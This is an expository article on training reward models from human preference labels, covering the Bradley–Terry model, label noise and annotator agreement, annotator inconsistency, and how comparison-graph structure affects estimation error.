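# Learning from weak and noisy preference labels

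## What a preference label records and what is fitted to it

Learning from preference labels means training an AI system on judgements that one response is better than another. Chatbot developers use it for qualities they can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. An annotator (a crowd worker, an expert or another AI system acting as a judge) reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers fit a model to many such labels to estimate each response's reward, a numerical score that the labels do not record directly. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards.

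In one comparison from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a numbered list of factors that runs to 356 words, and the other is a 53-word answer that the choice comes down to personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate how annotators disagree about length.

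When an annotator picks the shorter of two responses, the label records the prompt, the two texts and a single bit for the choice. It does not record the reason, or whether the annotator read the longer response to the end. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns against treating such labels as ground truth because people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure. The bit also does not record how strong the preference is. MultiPref asked its annotators whether the better response was slightly or significantly better, but the usual binary choice gives only a direction, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. A system that must weigh a risky action against a safe one needs to know the strength as well.

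### Why comparisons and not scores

Scores, such as ratings out of ten, can be converted into comparisons, but a comparison can't be converted back into two scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this makes scores better to collect, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people. Some of them, chosen at random, gave a number for each item, and the rest saw the same items in pairs and said which had the larger number. The researchers then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups.

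Direct comparison produced fewer mistakes and took less time than scoring in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, comparison had an error rate of 17% and a median time of 84 seconds, while scoring had an error rate of 46% and a median time of 305 seconds. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. People also calibrate their scores differently, so one person's 7 can be another's 5, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon.

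The case for comparisons is weaker than those figures suggest. A comparison carries at most one bit, so in the theoretical part of the same work, comparisons do better only when the noise in each judgement is low enough. Most of the tasks also had right answers, unlike most requests to a chatbot. The task most like chatbot annotation was rating advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between people. Comparisons had their smallest advantage of the seven tasks there, with 29% error against 31%.

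Comparisons probably prevailed in practice because they were convenient. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds over an average query, and about an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a backflip, a behaviour that had no obvious formula.

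### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to rewards one needs an assumption about how rewards produce picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of responses A and B. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap, and the model makes the probability of a pick depend on nothing else:

$$P(\text{annotator prefers A to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

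σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It gives 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at a gap of 1, and 95% at a gap of 3. Negative gaps give the complementary probabilities, so a response that trails by 1 wins 27% of the time.

Ernst Zermelo devised the formula for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the many ways of deriving it. The most informative derivation starts from odds. If annotators prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, then under the model they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, which is why one number per response is enough.

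So the model predicts the outcome for pairs that nobody has compared, but it rules out cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list cycles and differences between annotators among the ways real preferences violate the model. The exact shape of the curve matters much less. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted results are usually very similar.

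The Bradley–Terry formula also doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one possibility, in which each annotator has a fixed bias for or against every response, adds it to the reward, and picks the response with the larger total. If an annotator is drawn at random and the difference between their two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this interpretation, each annotator would always make the same choice when shown the same pair, so labels for that pair would vary only between annotators. The same formula can also result from randomness that is drawn anew at each comparison, and a single label per comparison isn't enough to distinguish the two interpretations. Real annotators do change their choices, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward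 Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 cases.

### Fitting rewards to labels

Maximum likelihood means choosing the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable. Number the labels from 1 to N, and let $w_i$ be the response that won comparison i and $l_i$ the one that lost. If the labels are independent given the rewards, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

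$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(r_{w_i} - r_{l_i})$$

Fitting means maximising this sum or, equivalently, minimising its negative, the logistic loss. If n annotators label the same pair and k of them prefer A, the sum for that pair is largest where $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = k/n$, which gives a gap of $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$. If three out of four annotators preferred the short necklace answer, the gap in its favour would be log 3, or about 1.1. With a single vote, the sum has no maximum, because the probability of the label keeps rising as the gap grows.

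This model is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each response has its own input, and for each comparison A's input is +1, B's is −1 and all the others are 0. The weights are then the rewards, and the weighted sum is $r_A - r_B$. The regression has no constant term because a constant would favour whichever response is listed first.

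The slope of $\log\sigma$ at a gap d is $1-\sigma(d)$, so during fitting each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a strength equal to the probability that the current model assigned to the opposite result. For a gap of 3, the strength is 0.05 if the label confirms the gap and 0.95 if it contradicts it.

Only gaps between rewards enter the formula, so only gaps are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability. In chatbot data, annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added for each prompt. So if a necklace answer has a reward of 2 and a bean recipe has a reward of 1, the labels give no evidence that the necklace answer is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such shifts do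 not change which language model is best under the usual objective, which penalises drift from a starting model. Practitioners choose the constants by convention, most often making the average reward zero.

Doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, a change that would be visible in the data. Raheja and Pochhi are therefore imprecise when they call the reward "scale-free" on the grounds that only differences count. However, the size of the rewards can't be separated from the consistency of the annotators using the labels alone. If all annotators became half as sensitive to quality, every fitted gap would halve, so a gap of 1 depends on both the responses and the annotators.

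### From a table of scores to a reward model

The logistic regression above fits a table with one free number per response. This suits a chatbot arena, a public contest in which visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In that case, the table has one number per chatbot. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

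In chatbot training data, by contrast, each response typically appears in only one comparison. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built a clean example in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with 1,000 prompts and 600 responses to each, arranged in 300,000 pairs that share no responses. A table with one number per response would need 600,000 numbers for 300,000 labels. The comparison graph, which has a node for each response and a link between any two that annotators compared, would consist of 300,000 disconnected pairs, each with its own arbitrary constant. The table would also have no entry for a new response.

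A reward model replaces the table with a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a reward. Developers usually start from a language model and add a layer that outputs one number. The loss stays the same, but the parameters are now the network's weights, which all responses share. The label on the necklace pair therefore shifts the reward of every response that the network treats as similar, so the network can combine evidence from many single comparisons. A wrong label also affects the rewards of similar responses.

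Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the same logistic loss, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y for prompt x, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference model.

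### Weak, noisy, sparse, inconsistent

Discussions of imperfect labels often run four conditions together, although a dataset can have one without the others.

Labels are weak when non-experts make them, but weak labels need not be bad. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues received one or two sentences of description per task, yet telling which of two clips looks more like a backflip takes no training. Noisy labels contain errors, which experts make too. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes a simulated teacher that has access to the true reward and still gives the wrong answer with a set probability.

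Labels are sparse when there are few per response. In their main experiment, Aouad and colleagues took labels from a gold reward model, a large fixed model that stands in for the true rewards. It always picked the response it scored higher, so the labels contain no error, but they are as sparse as labels can be. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the opposite case. It gathered 25 human ratings for every response to a set of open-ended prompts, on the view that several responses to such a prompt may be equally valid. Labels are inconsistent when annotators differ, and collecting more labels makes the inconsistency clearer but does not remove it.

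### Choice noise and label error

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. If two careful annotators independently compare responses with a reward gap of 1, both pick the better response with probability 0.73 × 0.73, about 0.53, and both pick the other with probability 0.27 × 0.27, about 0.07, so they agree about 61% of the time. They agree 91% of the time at a gap of 3 and 50% of the time at a gap of 0.

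Choice noise is the variation in careful judgements that comes from two responses being close in reward. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. Choice noise is also useful, because the model can learn the size of the reward gap from how the labels on a pair split. If annotators always picked the response with the higher reward, a thousand labels on one pair would reveal only the order.

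A label error is a recorded label that differs from the judgement a careful annotator would have given. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) names fatigue, misunderstanding and lack of attention as possible causes. These errors do not become less common as the choice gets easier. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a work on robot learning, contrasts two simulated teachers: a stochastic one, whose labels are noisy on close pairs, and a mistaken one, who corrupts labels on easy and hard pairs alike and so produces labels "that no reward function can explain". That phrase is roughly right for pairs with a wide gap but too strong for sparse data, where a table can explain any label on a pair that appears once. To allow for such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however wide the gap.

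A single label can't show whether a vote for the worse response is a recording error, because careful annotators also choose the worse response more than a quarter of the time when the reward gap is 1. Errors become visible across many comparisons, especially easy ones. If one label in ten is recorded the wrong way round, agreement between two annotators falls only from 61% to 57% at a gap of 1, but from 91% to 76% at a gap of 3. Errors on easy comparisons also do the most harm in fitting, because a label that contradicts a gap of 3 pushes the rewards about twenty times as hard as one that confirms it.

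## Measuring how noisy the labels are

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison. Measuring the noise means collecting a second label for some of them, which developers have to plan before annotation starts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators in four public datasets but could do so in only two. In PRISM, a collection of conversations that people held with chatbots and rated, no two people rated the same item. The published version of HelpSteer2 contains only averages, with no record of who gave which label.

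### Checks to run before fitting

Developers usually measure label noise by having two or more annotators label the same comparisons and counting how often they agree. A small share of the data is enough for this check. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected one label for most comparisons but took 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. The agreement rate doesn't show whether disagreements come from choice noise, label errors or real differences in what people want. It also misses mistakes that annotators share, because those count as agreement.

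Having the same annotator repeat a comparison after a delay measures label noise separately from disagreement between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons. They preferred the same response again in 74% of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of the 29 cases where they had called it slightly better. These groups are small, and some of the changes were to "about the same", but the difference is in the direction we would expect from choice noise.

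Repeated labels from one annotator are most informative alongside labels from different annotators on the same comparison. Suppose annotator j picks response A with probability $p_j$. If the annotator doesn't remember the first answer, a repeat agrees with it with probability $p_j^2 + (1-p_j)^2$. Averaged over annotators, this exceeds the agreement rate between two different annotators by exactly twice the variance of $p_j$. If the two rates are equal, the annotators are interchangeable on that comparison. If repeats agree much more often, the annotators differ in some lasting way. Repeats can't detect an annotator who misreads the instructions in the same way each time.

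Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels through a reward model.) In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They consider 15–20 repeats per person enough to estimate individual consistency. That seems optimistic, because with 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 75% can easily score anywhere between 55% and 95%. That many repeats will give a good average over a large group of annotators but are too few to rank them.

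Swapping the order of the two responses tests for position bias, a tendency to favour whichever comes first or second. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two responses were, saved effort by showing its repeated pairs in reverse order. But a changed answer could then come from either the order or the annotator's inconsistency, so some repeats should keep the original order. A simpler test is to check whether either position wins more often overall. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. That rules out a strong shared bias towards one position, but opposite biases among annotators would cancel out. In MultiPref, by contrast, Jha found 1.78 labels in favour of the second response for every one in favour of the first. Such a skew is evidence of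 position bias only if the developers assigned the positions at random.

The order of the responses matters far more for AI judges. The three that Jha tested reversed their choice on 45%, 25% and 24% of comparisons when the responses were swapped.

Rewording an item or question tests whether an annotator's judgement depends on the substance. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss an annotator who gave the maximum harm rating, 100, to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a reworded version of the same request. For this check to work, someone has to judge correctly that the two wordings are equivalent. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent, because the second adds a criterion. Rewording also can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers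 meant something else, since that person's answers will be consistent. Interviews with annotators are better at finding such misunderstandings. AI judges can also be sensitive to changes other than wording. When Jha changed only the required answer format, one judge gave the same answer on just 47% of 500 comparisons.

Items with known answers help identify annotators who click without reading. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, includes an attention question with a verifiable answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* used pairs of identical responses, and 46 of 48 ratings gave them the maximum similarity. Passing such a check shows that an annotator paid attention to an easy item, but it is weak evidence of care on a hard one. Developers often use their own labels as the reference because most preference questions have no known answer, but they make errors too.

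Asking annotators to justify their choices doesn't replace these checks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between responses and then, in 200 cases, showed them the rejected response as if they had picked it. They raised no objection in 91% of those cases, and many justified in writing the choice they had not made. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence for a label. The result doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants could no longer see the two responses side by side.

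### From agreement to a flip rate

Overlap gives an agreement rate, but correcting for errors requires a flip rate. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each annotator independently records the wrong one with probability ε. Two annotators then agree if both are right, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or if both are wrong, with probability $\varepsilon^2$. Their agreement rate a is the sum:

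$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The equation has a second solution, 1 − ε, because annotators who are nearly always wrong agree as often as annotators who are nearly always right. Choosing the smaller solution means assuming that annotators are right more often than not.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a forerunner of ChatGPT and report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With $a = 0.73$, the formula gives $(1-\sqrt{0.46})/2$, or about 0.16, which is roughly one wrong label in six.

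An agreement rate of a = 0.63 gives a flip rate of $(1-\sqrt{0.26})/2$, or about 0.25. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports this agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, so the 25% figure holds only if both groups were equally error-prone. When the two groups have different flip rates, the formula becomes $2a-1 = (1-2\varepsilon_1)(1-2\varepsilon_2)$. If the researchers never made a mistake, the crowd workers' flip rate would be 37%.

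Both results are too high if there is any choice noise, because the formula treats every disagreement as a mistake. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the better response. After flips, the recorded label favours that response with probability $q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to $2q-1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)$. Two recorded labels agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and so

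$$2a - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,(2c-1)$$

where c is the rate at which careful annotators would agree. The simple formula is the special case c = 1. At a reward gap of 1, where careful annotators agree 61% of the time, the simple formula assigns them a flip rate of 27% although they make no errors at all. If careful annotators would agree on 80% of the comparisons in a dataset, an observed agreement of 73% implies a flip rate of 6%, not 16%.

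Nobody observes c directly, but it is close to 1 on easy comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues labelled summaries themselves, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. The 80% figure implies a flip rate of at most about 11%. On comparisons they had discussed with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from one of them overlooking something, but discussion also lets people persuade each other, so the 95% can't be used in a formula that assumes independence.

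Shared mistakes have the opposite effect and make the estimated flip rate too low. In *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data with AI annotators, the AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time. The formula would give the AI annotators a flip rate of about 5%. But models with similar training may share habits, which can lead them to agree on wrong labels.

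### Agreement rates in published datasets

The earliest figures come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare four texts at a time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained experts with annotators from the general public on 209 pairs. Among recent datasets, *GDPval* (2025) had professionals judge work from their own occupations, and *SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators label each item, with four labels to choose from.

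| Source | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Researchers, four-way comparison | about 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Researchers and hired annotators, four-way comparison | 38–46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Hired annotators | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Annotators who produced the training data | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | A separate group, hired without a screening test | 77% |
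| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers and crowd workers | 63% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024 | Trained experts and the public, ties allowed | 70% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Human annotators | nearly 80% |
| *GDPval*, 2025 | Professionals | 71% |
| *SocialArena*, 2026 | Annotators with four labels to choose from | 57% |
| Wu, 2026 | New annotators and the labels in Bai and colleagues' dataset | 56% |

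In SocialArena's published figures, all three annotators agreed on 39% of items and two of the three agreed on 53%. A two-to-one split contains one agreeing pair out of three, so the pairwise agreement rate is 0.39 + 0.53/3, or about 57%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The table shows no clear rise in agreement over seven years, although the tasks differ too much to establish a trend. The professionals in GDPval took over an hour on an average comparison and agreed about as often as the contractors who compared short summaries in 2020, so haste is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

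Some papers report statistics that look much better than these rates for reasons unrelated to the quality of a single label. Cohen's kappa, $(a-a_e)/(1-a_e)$, corrects the agreement rate $a$ for chance, where $a_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator answered at random in their usual proportions. For two equally common answers, kappa equals $2a-1$, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. The correction breaks down when nearly all answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on all 400 judgements of one question, and kappa was undefined because chance agreement was also 100%.

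HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But Wang and colleagues computed it after keeping only the three annotations that agreed most, out of three to five per comparison, and discarding comparisons where even those three differed widely, so it describes the cleaned dataset and not how noisy the annotators were. If five annotators answered a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three answers would always match, and keeping those three would turn pure noise into perfect agreement.

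LLMAdBench reports a split-half reliability of about 0.97, which means that preferences estimated from one random half of its labels closely match those from the other half. This measures the reliability of averages, not of individual labels. If one kind of advertisement wins 60% of thousands of comparisons, both halves will show a win rate of about 60%, even though 40% of the individual labels go the other way.

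### Expert labels against crowd labels

Each comparison in MultiPref has two labels from crowd workers and two from screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group do not vary. Jha tested what happens when a developer uses only one group's labels. Because each group gives only two labels per comparison, its majority label depends on a rule for breaking ties. Across the rules Jha tried, the groups picked opposite winners on between 2.5% and 29.8% of comparisons.

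Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6% of the dataset) where each group was unanimous and no rule was needed. Experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these, including cases where only one group called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The second dataset was MT-Bench, in which the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had both judged answers to multi-turn questions. The two groups' labels differed on 30.5% of the 246 comparable items and were opposite on 8.5%.

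Part of the 9.2% would arise even if experts and crowd workers were interchangeable. Under the simple error model with a flip rate of 16%, both pairs of annotators would be unanimous on 53% of comparisons, and they would pick opposite winners on about 7% of those by chance. MultiPref's labels are probably noisier than that, since both pairs were unanimous on only 28% of comparisons. Regrouping the four annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the two groups. Jha reports no such control, so the 9.2% is better evidence that individual labels are unreliable than that experts have different preferences from crowd workers.

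Jha also ranked the six models in each dataset by their average results, once with each group's labels, and the two rankings were identical. Reversals can help a model in some comparisons and hurt it in others, so most of them cancel in the average. But the rankings matched largely because the models were far apart. Switching to the other group's labels moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Adjacent models swap places when that difference exceeds the gap between them. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Resampling the comparisons changed the ranking in 28% of cases.

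Adding models within the same range narrows the gaps between them. Ten evenly spaced models would be 2.2 points apart, and each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a one-in-five chance of swapping. Jha calculates an 86% chance that at least one model would change rank, rising to 99.97% with twenty models. The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, which Jha could check only roughly with six models. Even if the exact numbers are off, the problem applies to public leaderboards, which list far more than six models, many of them close together. Reward models train on individual labels, so a stable ranking doesn't protect them from noisy labels.

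The choice of group also affects how good an AI judge appears to be. Jha ran three open-weight judges on samples of 2,500 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. On comparisons where a judge gave the same answer in both orders, it agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. When Jha included all comparisons, the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval touched zero. The cause is unknown. Jha first suspected label noise, but that would make the gap largest for the most consistent judge, and the reverse was true. Another possibility, which Jha did not test, is that the judges learned crowd tastes from crowd-labelled training data. A claim that a judge matches humans 80% of the time is hard to interpret without knowing who the humans were.

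### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether annotators always have a preference to report. They draw on survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

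Neither dataset contains planned retests, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). Both rates are uncertain. In an appendix, they report a rate of 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those differ in ways that should change the rating, such as the age of a child at risk. For the other three, which make the same request in different words, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

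To find out what lies behind the inconsistency, they took the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given different ratings to exactly the same prompt and response from the same model. They sorted these into four types:

| Type of response | Meaning | Example, with one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference behind the answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
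| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Careless reading or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a statement about leaders of insurrections: 63, 85 | 1 |

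With only 44 cases, the percentages are imprecise. The share of non-attitudes, 57%, has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the last type has only one case. All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The researchers also sorted the cases partly by their own view of which content people could plausibly care about. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but generic content was one of their reasons for classifying a case that way. The data are also ratings rather than preference labels, and a person whose use of the scale varies by 40 points might still choose consistently between two replies to "Hello".

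Li and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They scored each annotator by how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changed verdict when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, although only the first result comes from filtering out inconsistent annotators. The simulation also has no baseline using a random half of the annotators, which would probably change some verdicts too, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose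 many borderline prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that noise averages out over many labels only if it has no consistent direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, so adding more annotators of the same mix would not remove that leniency from the average. The logic is correct, but their measure of consistency weakens the evidence. It counts annotators as less consistent if their ratings vary more within a theme. Prompts on one theme range from mild to severe, so someone who rates each by its severity will count as less consistent than someone who rates by topic alone.

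They also reject the idea that a richer noise model, with a fitted reliability for each annotator, would solve the problem. They think the four types need different remedies: developers should drop or down-weight non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, repair the task where it produces artifacts, and train on the rest. They argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. They also couldn't predict inconsistency from age, education, politics or other traits, so developers can't screen for it in advance and would have to measure it by repeating questions.

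Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier left out the workers who agreed least with others, and it did not help their reward model.

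## Fitting a model when comparisons are sparse

Most preference datasets have few labels per response, and repeated labels and other checks use up part of the labelling budget. A single vote on one pair gives no finite estimate of the gap, and the same can happen when pairs share responses. Suppose A beat B once and B beat C once, with no other comparisons. If both gaps equal g, the probability of the two labels is $\sigma(g)^2$, which is 53% at g = 1, 91% at g = 3 and 99.99% at g = 10. A larger gap always fits better, so the fitted gaps grow without limit. Software will still return numbers, but they depend on when the fitting stopped.

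If C then beats A in a third label, the three results form a cycle, and the best fit makes all three rewards equal, so one label has moved the estimated gaps from infinity to zero.

Zermelo and, later, Lester Ford worked out exactly when a finite estimate exists. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) restates their condition that, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. If one group never loses to the rest, as A never loses to B and C, the fit keeps improving as that group's rewards rise. If the two groups were never compared, every value of the gap between their rewards fits equally well. A dataset of unconnected pairs with one label each has both problems.

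A finite estimate requires a connected comparison graph, in which a path of compared pairs joins any two responses. Connecting 1,000 responses takes only 999 well-chosen pairs, but random pairing takes more because some responses are left out by chance. After m random pairs among n responses, about $n e^{-2m/n}$ responses have no comparison at all. With 1,000 responses, roughly 3,500 distinct pairs bring this number down to one, and the graph then has only about a 40% chance of being connected. Raising that chance to 96% takes 5,000 pairs.

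### How the shape of the graph affects the error

Two connected graphs with the same number of labels can give very different errors. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) explains the difference by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each label is a one-ohm resistor between two responses. The effective resistance between two responses is what a meter connected to both would read. Resistances in series add up, as errors do when the gap between A and D has to be worked out through B and C. Adding parallel resistors lowers the total, as averaging over independent routes lowers the error. For responses of similar quality, the standard error of a fitted gap is about twice the square root of the effective resistance.

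The spectral gap measures how well connected the whole graph is, whereas effective resistance describes one pair. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each response's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number of comparisons between each pair elsewhere. The gap is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few links connect two large parts.

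The table compares three ways of distributing 499,500 labels among 1,000 responses of similar quality. A chain compares each response only with its neighbours. A star compares one central response with every other response. The complete graph has one label for every pair.

| Graph | Labels per compared pair | Largest effective resistance | Standard error of that gap | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
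| Chain | 500 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| Star | 500 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 500 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 1,000 |

The chain estimates gaps between neighbours accurately, but its standard error for the gap between its two ends is about thirty times that of the complete graph. The star compares only 999 distinct pairs but does nearly as well as the complete graph. A bottleneck has a similar effect to a long chain. If only ten labels connect two groups of responses, the standard error of a gap between the groups cannot fall below about 0.6, however many labels compare responses within each group.

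Han, Luo and Xu prove that, with high probability, the error of every fitted gap is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between responses i and j, $\lambda_2$ is the spectral gap, and n is the number of responses. The constant depends on how widely the true rewards are spread. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the pair. The second comes from the curvature of the logistic function and affects every pair.

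This second term can matter even when a pair has many labels. In one example, two responses with a true gap of log 4 are each compared L times with all the other responses, which are never compared with one another. With 1,000 responses and L = 50, the random error in the fitted gap is about 0.013, but the gap is also too large by about 0.015 on average. Adding responses to the graph shrinks the random error but not the overestimate, which is 3/(4L) and shrinks only with more labels per pair.

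If the graph is well connected and annotators compare each pair at most once, the effective resistance is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons that include response i. Estimating the difference between two similar responses with a standard error of 0.3 would then take about 90 comparisons for each response, but chatbot datasets usually have one.

The theorem applies to randomly chosen pairs as long as the average number of comparisons per response, calculated from the probability of the least likely pair, grows faster than $(\log n)^2$, where n is the number of responses. For 1,000 responses, $(\log n)^2$ is about 48, which would mean roughly 24,000 pairs, but an asymptotic condition is only a rough guide at any particular size. Earlier work required only a multiple of $\log n$ comparisons per response for graphs in which all pairs are equally likely. The theorem's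 requirement is stricter because some pairs can be far more likely than others.

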